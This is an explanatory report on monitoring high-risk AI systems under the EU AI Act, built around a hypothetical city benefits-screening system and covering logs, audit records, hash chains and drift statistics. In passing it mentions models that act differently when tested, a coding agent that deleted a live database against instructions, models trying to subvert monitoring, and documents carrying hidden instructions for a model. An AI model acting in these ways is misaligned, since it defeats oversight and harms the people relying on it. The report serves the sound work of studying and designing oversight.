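# Runtime monitoring of high-risk AI systems: what to record, how to test the controls, and what pilots can show

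## What runtime monitoring of a high-risk AI system involves

Runtime monitoring means recording and checking what an AI system does while people are using it and its outputs are making or shaping real decisions. It matters most for high-risk systems, whose errors can seriously harm people's safety, rights or access to services.

EU law defines "high-risk" more narrowly. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can qualify under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. The system may be a product, or the safety component of a product, that must pass an outside assessment under EU product law. Or its use may be listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes deciding who receives essential public benefits.

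A hypothetical city receives 100,000 benefit applications a year. An AI system screens each one and recommends either "approve" or "investigate", and a caseworker then decides. Within the system, a language model extracts facts from the form and the attached documents, ordinary software looks up the applicant's income in official registers, and a statistical model uses the results to calculate a risk score. The system recommends investigation for one application in ten, or 10,000 a year.

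The system is high-risk even though a caseworker makes the final decision. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page describes a nearly identical system, which flags applications for a human to examine, and classes it as high-risk because a flag exposes the applicant to scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal. Software that only chooses which office handles an application is not in the high-risk class. The Act's preamble, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 58* page, adds that people who apply for public assistance typically depend on it and are vulnerable in relation to the authority.

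Two organisations are responsible for such a system. The provider, here a software company, develops the system or commissions its development, and puts it on the market. The deployer, here the city, uses it in its own work. The definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page make the same distinction. Monitoring is awkward because neither organisation sees everything. The company knows how the model works and what changed in the latest version, while the city knows who received money and who complained.

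A signal is any recorded fact about a system in use that can show whether it is working as intended. Examples are a score, a missing payslip, and the number of seconds a caseworker spent on a file. A log is a time-stamped record of events that the system produces automatically, and the AI Act requires high-risk systems to support one. Some signals come from outside the logs, such as from an appeal hearing.

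A monitor examines signals and raises an alarm. It can be a person, a fixed rule, a statistical test or another AI model. A control is a measure meant to prevent, detect or correct a failure. If the city's payment software can withhold money only after a caseworker has signed off, that restriction is a control, and so is the caseworker's review. A weekly test that raises an alarm when "investigate" recommendations jump is a monitor, and someone has to act on the alarm before anything is corrected.

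Ground truth is the correct answer or real outcome used to judge an output. For the city, it is whether the applicant was entitled to the benefit. The city often learns this late, and for many applications it never does.

### Why tests before release fall short

Before the launch, the provider would normally test the system on old applications whose correct results the city already knew. A good score would be useful, but it would measure performance only on those applications. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) observe that most tests before release take place in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use. They also cite cases in which models detected that they were being tested, so some models may behave differently once in service.

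*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites failures by AI agents that internal assessments had rated as capable. Agents are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. A coding assistant from Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and a New York City government chatbot gave businesses illegal advice.

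The same researchers also tested how much success depends on wording. They had a language model rephrase each task in five ways without changing its meaning. Sensitivity to the rewording varied substantially between models, and the newest were modestly better. Most models handled simulated technical faults, such as a tool timing out, better than rewording. Sensitivity to wording is a concern for a benefits office because applicants describe the same household in many ways, and a test set contains only some of them.

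Even an identical input can produce different outputs. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), one covering general research tasks and the other simulated customer service, and ran every task five times. Where a model allowed it, they turned off the deliberate randomness in its word choice, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding errors and server load. They scored each task's consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded, and averaged the scores over all tasks. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the score measures only repeatability. Consistency was low across all the models. Over two years of new releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, and much less than accuracy.

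In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent running on the model Sonnet attempted 87 tasks five times each. It passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 every time, so a single run could not have shown which successes were repeatable. Results barely varied on most tasks, but about a quarter showed more variation, some widely. In a separate campaign on 50 of the same tasks, with the same configuration, results varied on 46 percent, which suggests that even the amount of instability is hard to measure with a short test. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) attributes such failures to randomness during execution, ambiguity in the task description and variability in the agent's behaviour.

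None of these experiments involved benefit claims. A conventional scoring formula always returns the same score for the same numbers, so the city's risk of inconsistent results comes mainly from the language model that extracts the facts. Still, if a second run would have changed the recommendation for 1 percent of applications, the treatment of 1,000 people a year would depend on which run the city happened to use.

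People also change their behaviour once a system is in place. Researchers at the University of St.Gallen and in Rotterdam ran twelve studies with more than 13,000 participants and found that people present themselves differently when they know that an AI is assessing them. Job applicants stress their analytical abilities and play down intuition and emotion, according to the Rotterdam School of Management. Benefit claimants may plausibly react in a similar way, though this is an inference. If claimants and their advisers learn that a certain phrase triggers an investigation, they will avoid it, and the provider's old applications were written before anyone had a reason to do so. Caseworkers adapt as well. A participant in one of NIST's workshops asked how to document "interpretive drift", meaning how users change their behaviour as they work with a system.

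### One application, from form to complaint

A part-time cleaner whose wages change from week to week applies to the city for housing support. The system receives her form, three payslips and an entry from the wage register. Signals to monitor at this step include when the documents arrived, whether any pages are unreadable and when the register was last updated. A rise in unreadable pages across many applications could reveal a faulty scanner before it leads to a wrong decision.

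The system returns "investigate" with a risk score of 0.71, above the cut-off of 0.60. Its stated reason is that the register shows more income than the applicant declared. The monitoring record of this output includes the score, the cut-off, the reason and the model version. It can also include the execution path, which is the sequence of lookups and messages that led to the score. Here the path would show that the register had counted one back payment twice.

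The caseworker spends forty seconds on the file, never opens the payslips, and accepts the system's recommendation not to approve the claim. If he had approved it, his decision would have been an override, which is a human decision that departs from the system's recommendation. The signals are his decision, the time he took and the documents he opened. One file handled this way does not prove carelessness, because some files are simple, but a thousand would give a supervisor good reason to investigate.

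The payment software then carries out the caseworker's decision by holding back the money and sending a letter. Its records can show a mismatch between the decision and the action, such as a hold that began before the caseworker signed.

Seven weeks later an investigator finds the double entry and confirms that the cleaner was entitled to the money all along. That finding is the ground truth. The seven-week delay is also a signal, because it did harm even though the final answer was right. In the meantime she has complained, reporting that she has fallen behind on her rent, which the city's own records don't show.

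Her case is unusually well documented because somebody investigated it. The system recommends approval for 90,000 other applications a year, and where caseworkers simply follow it, nobody checks whether those claimants were entitled. A wrong approval rarely produces a complaint, because the person who gains from it has little reason to complain. Complaints also undercount wrongful delays. Dai and colleagues, whom Rao and colleagues cite, note that people may not report a problem when reporting is too burdensome or they do not know they can. Investigators also make mistakes, so what the city treats as ground truth is sometimes only the best answer available.

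### NIST's survey of the field

The NIST report, which the agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published in March 2026, covers how organisations monitor such systems in practice. Rao and colleagues held three online workshops in April and May 2025: one with 33 specialists from federal agencies, one with 26 outside experts, and one with 157 members of NIST's AI consortium, including model developers, deployers and independent evaluators. The team also reviewed 87 papers, starting with 23 and finding the rest through citations and participants' suggestions. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' statements by theme, and the team applied the same themes to excerpts from the papers.

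The result is six categories of monitoring. The middle column below paraphrases examples from the NIST report, and the right column gives a counterpart in the hypothetical city.

| Category | Example from the NIST report | Counterpart in the benefits system |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether a model has become stale | Share of "investigate" flags that investigators confirm |
| Operational | Speed on given hardware, and downtime | Hours in which the wage register fails to respond |
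| Human factors | How well people and the system perform together over time | How often caseworkers override, and how often rightly |
| Security | Whether a model tries to subvert its monitoring | Uploaded documents with hidden instructions for the language model |
| Compliance | Whether use stays within the model company's rules | Staff use of the risk score for a purpose the city never authorised |
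| Large-scale impacts | Side effects of use, including those the system cannot record | Eligible people who stop applying |

Operational and compliance monitoring received less attention than other categories in both the workshops and the papers. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop statements than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues read as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the subject. Security made up a larger share of the literature than of the workshop statements.

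The main finding is that the field is immature. Rao and colleagues describe best practices, validated methods and even common terminology as "nascent". One participant said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Others did not know what their organisation planned to do after a monitor found an anomaly. Participants also reported scattered logs, high costs, a shortage of qualified staff and a lack of good ground truth. On ground truth, the report quotes Dolin and colleagues, who write that correct labels after deployment are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable".

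The workshops are evidence of what practitioners find hard, but they did not measure how many failures any monitor catches. The organisers worked from notes rather than recordings, and the literature search stopped in June 2025, so newer methods are missing. There may well be methods the participants had not heard of, and the report acknowledges that relevant research outside AI may have gone unnoticed. Still, more than 200 people from government, industry and universities keep asking for basic guidance, so a deployer should not assume that a commercial monitoring product comes with proof that it works.

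### Three questions and four views

The six categories help a city list the signals it could monitor, but they do not rank those signals, and no city can afford to monitor them all. The city has to decide how much to record, because every extra record costs money and may expose an applicant's private life. It also has to find a way to show that a control, such as the caseworker's review, catches real failures in live operation. If it begins with a pilot, a deployment limited in users, places, tasks or time, it has to judge how far the results would apply to wider use.

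What to monitor depends largely on which signals one trusts most, and there are four competing views. Some people put records first and want enough detail to reconstruct any single decision, so that the cleaner could learn exactly why the city held back her money. Others favour statistics and want to track accuracy, outcomes and drift (change over time in the inputs, or in their relation to the correct answers) across all 100,000 applications, because no single file reveals a pattern of errors. A third group wants checks before each action takes effect, because even a perfect record of a wrongly withheld payment comes too late for someone who needed the money for rent. A fourth looks first to the caseworkers who oversee the system, and wants evidence that they notice its mistakes and have the time and authority to correct them.

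## The case for records that let a decision be reconstructed

The cleaner wants to know why the city held back her housing support. Suppose the city had kept only the result, "investigate", and the date. An investigator could review her claim and find that she was entitled to the money, but probably could not work out why the system had flagged her. By then the register's owner may have corrected the entry, the provider may have replaced the scoring model, and the caseworker is unlikely to remember a file he had open for forty seconds. The fault would remain, and the system would flag the next person with a back payment.

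Now suppose the city had also kept a copy of what the register lookup returned that morning. The investigator would see the same back payment on two lines, which clears the applicant and points to the lookup software rather than the language model that read her payslips. The investigator could then search for every other application in which a payment reference appears twice, and the city could pay those people too, including the ones who never complained. The best argument for detailed records is that one complaint can lead to the correction of many decisions. Statistics might reveal a general problem with back payments, and a check before payment might have prevented this hold, but the city could not use either to explain to the applicant what happened in her case.

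### What the AI Act requires

Article 12 of the AI Act requires providers to ensure that high-risk systems can log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current wording, with the changes of July 2026 marked. The logs must serve three purposes: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, supporting the provider's monitoring once the system is on the market, and supporting the deployer's monitoring. The article doesn't list what the logs of a benefits system must contain. It gives such a list only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, where the logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it.

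The provider (under Article 19) and the deployer (under Article 26(6)) must each keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Six months would cover the cleaner's complaint, which took seven weeks to resolve, but might not cover a court appeal. The provider must keep its technical documentation available for ten years, so an inspector who arrives in year three could find a full description of the system's design but no logs of its decisions.

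Under Article 21, a national authority that makes a reasoned request can obtain the logs the provider controls. Article 26 requires deployers to cooperate with authorities.

Other provisions require the city and the provider to use the information. Under Article 26(5), the city must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authority. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system exists, following a written plan. Deployers can supply some of those data, which matters here because the software company never sees who appealed.

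Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it or the deployer learns of the incident. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the causes. Without a record of what the system did, a company would probably struggle to establish a causal link within two weeks. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so seven weeks without housing support might count, depending on whether the city had committed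 such a breach.

### Duties that start at different times

The logging duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Articles 12, 19, 21 and 26 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include benefits screening, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. According to its preamble, technical standards were late and national supervision was slow to be set up. The wording of the logging duties and of Article 73 did not change. The only change to Article 72 concerns the template for the provider's monitoring plan. The Commission had until February 2026 to adopt a binding template, and it now has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance that includes one. Providers of Annex III systems will then have three months to use it before the logging duties begin.

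Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter of the Act, which the amendment did not postpone. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026), a draft paper on what the records of AI agents would have to contain, concludes that incident reporting has applied since 2 August 2026. The Act's text leaves this uncertain, because the rules that define high-risk systems are in the postponed part, and Article 111 exempts systems that reach the market before the new date unless their design later changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. On that reading, a city that launched its benefits system in mid-2027 and never redesigned it could run it for three years without the Act requiring any logs.

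Mahale also points out a gap between the right to an explanation and the duty to keep logs. Under Article 86, when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system, a person who considers that the decision harms them has a right to a clear explanation. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Mahale dates this right from August 2026 too. If that is correct, for the sixteen months until December 2027 an applicant can demand an explanation, but nobody has a duty under the Act to keep the logs that would support one.

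### Standards that are still drafts

The EU leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards. A provider that follows one is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement, but only once the standard has been published in the EU's *Official Journal*. Two draft standards cover logging. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) opened the European draft, prEN 18229-1 (*AI trustworthiness framework*), for comment on 28 May 2026 and plans to publish it on 30 May 2027. It builds on an international draft, ISO/IEC 24970 (*Artificial intelligence*, 2025). In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) reported in June that the international text had reached the final-draft stage and that neither standard was finished. In September, Mahale found no harmonised standard for the Act in the *Official Journal*.

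CEN's draft defines the goal most exactly. For the purposes of Article 12, traceability means that an authority or the provider can use the logs to reconstruct how the system was functioning, well enough to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The draft also ties some duties to the severity of possible harm. Where harm would be irreversible, the provider must ensure that logs last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it, which could take far longer than six months.

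Critics of the Act can object that none of this specifies what a benefits log must contain. According to Mahale, the delegation is circular. Article 12 leaves the content open, and the Commission's request for a standard requires only that the standard cover every element of Article 12. An authority that exercises its right of access therefore receives a record with whatever level of detail the provider chose.

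This is a fair description of the law today, but there is a good reason not to fix the fields centrally. The ISO/IEC draft acknowledges that developers cannot fully know what is worth logging until a system is running, and that the answer changes over time. For example, few legislators would have thought of counting how often a payment reference appears in a register extract. Both drafts therefore base the choice of events on risk, and the ISO/IEC text obliges organisations to explain and justify their criteria in the technical documentation. The provider keeps a great deal of discretion, but an auditor would at least have written reasons to challenge.

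### A debugging log and an audit record

Most software already produces logs, but developers write them to find out why a component crashed or slowed down, so a city that has them may have less of what it needs than it assumes. An entry from the morning of the cleaner's application might read "register lookup succeeded, 340 milliseconds, 14 rows". An engineer can see from this that the connection worked, but it is no use to the cleaner's lawyer because it includes neither the case number nor the contents of the 14 rows.

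An audit record is for people who did not build the system and may not trust those who did. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) argues that audit means producing evidence for auditors, regulators and incident investigators, and "is not logging tagged for compliance". Tallam's unit of audit is the decision rather than the software component.

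The difference affects which events a provider thinks to record. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of the two drafts by a German engineering association, lists the information that the international draft requires. Much of it concerns errors: codes, severity, failed operations, retries and recovery steps. The rest is timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. In the cleaner's case, no component reported an error. The register responded, the software added up the lines it received, and the model calculated a score, so a log that recorded only errors would have included none of these steps.

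A full audit record for her application could look like this. The details are invented, like the city itself.

| Field | Entry | Use to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Case identifier | HS-2028-031877, used by every component | Links the lookup, the score, the decision and the letter |
| Time | 14 March 2028: recommendation 10:42:07, file opened 11:15:00, decision 11:15:40, hold 11:16:02 | Establishes the order of events |
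| Model and configuration version | Extraction model 4.2, scoring model 2.7, cut-off 0.60 | Allows a rerun on the same version |
| Input reference | Links to stored copies of the form, three payslips and the register extract of 10:41:58 | Shows the data as the system received them |
| Output | "Investigate", score 0.71; register income €3,800, declared income €3,420 | Gives the reason that the caseworker saw |
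| Rule applied | Refer any score of 0.60 or more; hold payment during an investigation | Separates the city's policy from the model's calculation |
| Person responsible | Caseworker 208, who accepted the recommendation | Identifies who can answer questions |
| Action taken | Payment held, letter sent | Shows what happened to the applicant |

The input reference matters most in this case because it points to a stored copy of the register extract, which lists a back payment of €380 twice. That duplicate accounts for the whole difference between €3,800 and €3,420. If the record had pointed to the live register instead, a later correction there would have erased the evidence. The record names the caseworker but contains little about how carefully he read the file, which belongs in records of how people use the system.

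### From the sequence of steps to the cause

The investigator can now test whether the duplicate caused the flag by removing the extra €380 and recalculating the score. If the score drops below 0.60, the duplicate caused the flag. This works because the benefits system runs its steps in a fixed order and its scoring formula has no randomness.

AI agents make this much harder, because they choose each step based on the previous one, partly at random. Mahale built a small artificial example in which the true causes are known. Four steps each produce a 0 or a 1. Steps 1 and 3 do not affect the result. Step 2 retrieves a fact, and step 4 acts on it, copying step 2's value nine times in ten and reversing it otherwise. The result is the average of steps 2 and 4. In the run Mahale examined, the steps produced 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the result was 1.

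One way to test whether a step affected the result is to replay the run many times with that step redrawn at random and measure how far the average result moves. If the replay reuses the original random numbers for all later steps, redrawing the irrelevant step 1 has no effect, while redrawing the decisive step 2 lowers the average from 1 to 0.5. If the later steps are also redrawn, the test can't distinguish the two, because step 2 is redrawn in both cases and the average falls to 0.5 either way.

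The second test needs a record of those random numbers, or of the key that generates them. According to Mahale, keeping this record adds no overhead if developers plan for it, but it is impossible to add afterwards. Even with the record, the test fails on about one run in ten. When step 4 reverses step 2's value, their contributions cancel out, and the decisive step also scores zero.

"Cause" also has more than one sensible meaning. Mahale compared the second test with an earlier rule that looks for the last step at which changing the action still changes the outcome. The two methods gave different steps in 52 of 60 runs, and in each of those 52 the rule selected the action while the test selected the retrieval that led to it. A provider that blames one component should therefore state which meaning of "cause" it is using.

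Mahale bases twelve requirements for records on these results, including copies of outside data as the system read them and details of the software and hardware. No provider has tried them, and the counterexample, a chain of four coin flips, is much simpler than a working agent. But it does show that a complete list of steps does not always identify the cause.

### How a hash chain exposes tampering

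An outsider also needs some assurance that nobody has edited the record. After a complaint, the city or the provider may have a motive to alter it.

A hash function turns any text into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, and a good function gives an unrelated code if a single character changes. In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's code from that entry and the previous entry's code. A toy formula for this multiplies the previous code by 7, adds the new entry, and keeps the last two digits. The chain starts from 0.

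| Entry | Original chain | Entry 2 changed to 400 | Entry 2 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk score in hundredths: 71 | 0 + 71 = 71, code **71** | code **71** | code **71** |
| 2. Seconds spent on the file: 40 | 497 + 40 = 537, code **37** | 497 + 400 = 897, code **97** | (missing) |
| 3. Day of the month on which the hold began: 14 | 259 + 14 = 273, code **73** | 679 + 14 = 693, code **93** | 497 + 14 = 511, code **11** |

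Suppose someone at the city wants the review to look careful and changes 40 seconds to 400. An auditor who recalculates the chain gets 97 for the second entry, but the stored code is 37. If the forger overwrites that code as well, the mismatch moves to the third entry, where the auditor calculates 93 but the stored code is 73. Deleting the second entry also leaves a mismatch, because the third entry's code then comes out as 11 instead of the stored 73.

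A forger could recalculate every later code and hand over a chain with no mismatches. The city can make this detectable by regularly sending the latest code to someone outside its control, such as a supervisory authority. If the authority received 73 on the day of the hold, a chain that now ends in 93 is evidence of tampering. The outside copy also shows whether someone has deleted the newest entries, which have no later codes to protect them.

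The toy formula would be useless in practice, since changing 40 seconds to 240 also gives 37. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, whose codes are so long that finding a substitute entry with the same code is infeasible. Tallam reports that a prototype's tamper-evident record worked as designed and that reconstruction succeeded in every trial. But the prototype covered only the core of a larger design, and Tallam has not yet tested the full system on a benchmark with live agents.

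A hash chain cannot show that an event never entered the log. If the payment software held the money without writing an entry, or if someone switched logging off for an hour, the entries before and after the gap would still fit together, because each code depends only on the entries that exist. An auditor can find the gap only by comparing the log with an independent source, such as the bank's list of payments or the numbers that the application portal issued. If the portal issued 100,000 case numbers in a year and the log contains 99,400, 600 applications need explaining. CEN's draft helps somewhat, because it also counts an expected change that fails to occur as an event. For example, a system could log that no caseworker had decided a claim within ten days.

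### What one company built

There is little evidence on how development teams put such duties into practice. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, studied a startup with about ten people in development and related roles, where Jarvers was the AI governance officer. Its products were not high-risk, but management wanted to prepare. In November 2025, eight employees spent 90 minutes going through 14 requirements drawn from the Act and ranking possible actions by impact and effort. Logging ranked high on both. The team then set up Langfuse, an open-source tool for tracing what an AI application does at each step, to meet Article 12 and to debug the product. One engineer explained that the team could now "trace exactly what happened", whereas before it had relied on customers' often incomplete descriptions of errors.

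The developers supported logging because they wanted it anyway. They were less supportive of duties that mainly serve auditors. The chart shows technical documentation and formal risk management as low impact and high effort, and the developers called the benefit of documentation beyond compliance "negligible". Logs built for developers' own needs will probably be good for explaining bugs, but developers are most likely to leave out the fields that only an outsider needs, such as the rule applied and the person responsible.

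The tool did not complete the company's monitoring either. The company still planned to add a formal process for customer feedback and a protocol for human evaluation, and the team was waiting for the Commission's template before writing its post-market monitoring plan. Seven of the eight participants agreed that governance competes with product improvements for time and resources. The result may not generalise, because this was one small company with an author on its staff. A public authority with decades-old payment software would probably find the work harder.

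### Logs in many hands

The cleaner's case passed through several organisations. The software company logged the extraction and the score. If it rents its language model from another firm, that firm may hold the log of the model's work. The register's owner logged the lookup, and the city's payment software logged the hold. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep logs only when those logs are under their own control, so, as Mahale observes, no one has to hold the whole sequence. If each organisation uses its own case numbers and their clocks differ by a few seconds, an investigator may not be able to tell which lookup belonged to which claim. Participants in the NIST workshops also complained that logs were scattered.

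Part of the remedy is simply to have every component pass on the same case identifier and to state in the documentation who holds which part of the record. Article 25(4) gives the software company some leverage, since it requires a written agreement with component suppliers on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Free and open-source tools are exempt unless they are general-purpose AI models. It is less clear whether a public register counts as a supplier, so the city may have to negotiate that access itself.

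Decisions are also harder to reconstruct when agents delegate work to other agents. A member of staff may instruct a planning agent, which passes a task to a second agent, which uses a tool to change a record. According to Tallam, existing authorisation systems typically reduce this chain to the most recent caller. The log would then show that the second agent changed the record, but not on whose authority. Tallam's design keeps the whole chain and allows each link to pass on only part of its own powers. A benefits office's payment software would also have to read and store the chain, which older software may not be able to do.

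### A perfect record of a wrong decision

Even if the city solved all these problems, it could still record a mistake accurately. Every line in the cleaner's record is true: the lookup returned €3,800, the score was 0.71, the rule called for a referral, and the caseworker accepted it. An auditor applying CEN's definition of traceability could confirm that the right version ran within its intended purpose. The double entry was in the stored extract from the first day, but nobody had a reason to look for it until an investigator opened the case seven weeks later.

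Even complete records of the 90,000 recommended approvals would not show which applicants were entitled, because that information is not in the system.

Supporters of detailed records can reply that the other approaches depend on them. The city cannot calculate an error rate without knowing what the system recommended, and it cannot correct a decision it cannot find. This is a strong reason to keep a basic record of every case, but a weaker reason to spend the whole monitoring budget on records. A city that did so could answer people who complain but would know very little about errors that nobody reports.

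## The case for measuring accuracy, drift and outcomes

Suppose the wage register changes its software and starts listing many more back payments twice. The city's system then wrongly flags another 2,000 eligible people a year, for the same reason it flagged the cleaner, and the share of its recommendations that are wrong rises from 5 percent to 7 percent. Even with complete logs, the city won't know about the increase unless somebody counts the mistakes.

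Statisticians, clinical AI researchers and the supervisors of banks' models want monitoring to start with results. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes current checks on clinical AI as sporadic and reactive, and warns that significant harm may have occurred by the time clinicians notice a decline. *High Time for Pathology AI* summarises a study by Vela and colleagues in which 91 percent of 128 model-dataset pairs got worse over time. The article cautions that this is not an estimate of how many tools in use will decline.

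### Errors, calibration and subgroups

Assume that 10,000 of the city's 100,000 applicants are not entitled to the benefit. The system flags 7,500 of them and recommends approval for the other 2,500. It also wrongly flags 2,500 people who are entitled. That makes 5,000 wrong recommendations, or 5 percent. After the fault in the register, wrongful flags rise to 4,500, which raises the error rate to 7 percent.

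The fault also damages calibration, the match between risk scores and real frequencies. Among applicants with scores near 0.70, about 70 percent should turn out not to be entitled. Before the fault, investigators confirmed 75 percent of the flags. Since the fault, they have confirmed 7,500 of 12,000, or 62.5 percent, although the scores look much the same. A model can lose its calibration and still rank people in the right order, but because the city's cut-off is fixed, too many people will cross it if every score is too high.

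An overall error rate can hide a large increase in errors for a small group. If seasonal workers make up 5 percent of applicants and their error rate jumps from 5 to 25 percent, the overall rate rises only from 5 to 6 percent, assuming the rate for everyone else stays at 5 percent. If the rate for everyone else fell by about one percentage point, the overall rate would not change.

Accuracy measures also leave out some of what happens to people, such as the cleaner's rent arrears. Dolin and colleagues want hospitals to track treatment patterns, delays and patient outcomes as well as the model's errors, and a city could do the same with waiting times, appeals and arrears.

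### Changed inputs and changed meanings

Drift can take two forms, which call for different tests. In input drift (also called covariate shift), the mix of cases changes but the right answer for any given case stays the same. This happens, for example, if a large employer closes and more people with several part-time jobs apply. In concept drift, the right answer for the same inputs changes. If the city council raises the income limit, a household that was not entitled in May could be entitled in June with exactly the same form. The city can detect input drift from the applications alone, but to detect concept drift it generally needs labelled cases (those with known ground truth).

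A common measure of input drift is the population stability index (PSI). An analyst sorts cases into bins and compares each bin's share of live cases with its share in a baseline period:

PSI = sum over bins of (live share − baseline share) × ln(live share ÷ baseline share)

The error rates in the last column are invented, to show what the index leaves out.

| Applicants | Baseline share | Live share | Contribution to PSI | Error rate in this group |
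|---|---|---|---|---|
| One job, steady wages | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.80) = 0.022 | 1% |
| One job, varying wages | 30% | 30% | 0 | 5% |
| Several jobs | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(1.50) = 0.041 | 15% |
| All | 100% | 100% | **0.063** | 5.0% before, 6.4% after |

*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) gives 0.2 as the standard industry threshold for an alarm. A PSI of 0.063 is far below that, yet the system now makes 1,400 more mistakes a year, only because more applicants belong to the group it handles badly. The index is also symmetrical, so if the shares moved back from 40/30/30 to 50/30/20, it would again be 0.063, even though the error rate would fall. PSI measures how much the mix has changed, so someone still has to find out whether the change does any harm.

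PSI raises false alarms when there are few cases. Singh simulated 30 days of monitoring on a public dataset of incomes, drawing each day's cases from the baseline data so that there was no real drift. PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days at 50 cases a day, on an average of 12 days at 150 cases, on fewer than two at 200, and on none at 300 or more. This is mostly because chance differences produce a higher PSI in smaller samples. With ten bins and a large baseline, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 9 divided by the number of cases, which is 0.18 for 50 cases. Singh's dataset also had 14 features in which a chance difference could appear.

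The city receives about 400 applications per working day, enough for a daily check on applicants as a whole. A group that makes up 5 percent of applicants submits only about 20 a day, so the city would have to pool three weeks of that group's applications to reach 300.

A detector that raises few alarms may be missing real drift. In the same simulation, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a test that compares whole distributions rather than one feature at a time, gave hardly any false alarms but missed almost all the drift that Singh introduced by shifting people's ages. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, did best overall and detected the drift on up to 90 percent of the affected days. These results come from one dataset and one altered feature, which is a reason for the city to test its detector on its own data before relying on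 it.

### Alarms that someone checks every week

The false-alarm rate of a standard statistical test applies to a single test. If the city tests a fresh batch of files every week, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93 percent. Staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms. There are two main remedies.

One method is the cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, which adds up small excesses until the total is large enough to raise an alarm. Suppose auditors check 100 randomly chosen files a week. They expect five errors and want to detect a rise to seven, so they use the midpoint, six, as their reference. Each week they add the number of errors to a running total and subtract six. If the total falls below zero, they reset it to zero. They raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold, which in this example is also six.

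| Week | Errors in 100 files | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 5 |
| 5 | 9 | 8 (alarm) |

The run of bad weeks triggers the alarm, although no single week looks remarkable. Even at a true error rate of 5 percent, about one week in 16 has nine or more errors. With these settings, false alarms occur about once every 75 weeks, and a real rise to 7 percent triggers an alarm after about seven weeks on average. A higher threshold would make false alarms rarer but detection slower. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* lists earlier studies that applied CUSUM methods to medical AI.

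The other remedy is an "anytime-valid" test, which limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole period, however often anyone looks. A simple version keeps a score that starts at 1. The auditor multiplies it by 0.07 ÷ 0.05 = 1.4 for each wrong recommendation and by 0.93 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.979, for each correct one. If the true error rate is 5 percent, these factors average exactly 1, so the score does not grow on average. By a theorem known as Ville's inequality, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is then at most 5 percent. If the city sets its alarm at 20, that limit on false alarms holds even if it checks every day for years.

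If the true rate is 7 percent from the start, the score reaches 20 after roughly 800 cases. Detection takes longer if the system works well for a long time and then declines. After 1,000 cases at 5 percent, the score will typically have shrunk to about 0.03, and if the rate then rises to 7 percent, the score needs around 1,700 more cases to reach 20. CUSUM avoids this delay because its total never falls below zero, but it will eventually give a false alarm. If a city expects trouble at an unknown date, CUSUM is probably the better main alarm. Dolin and colleagues recommend related anytime-valid methods for organisations that run many monitors at once, such as one for each feature and subgroup.

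Dolin and colleagues also separate testing whether the data have changed at all from testing whether performance has fallen by more than a margin the organisation set in advance. A single alarm tends to blur the two. To set the margin, the city must decide how large a decline it will tolerate, which is not a statistical question. Their position paper does not show that hospitals using such tests catch more failures. In their proposed sequence, staff test performance only after a test for changed data has raised an alarm, so a city that followed it strictly could miss a loss of accuracy like the one in the PSI example.

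### What ground truth costs

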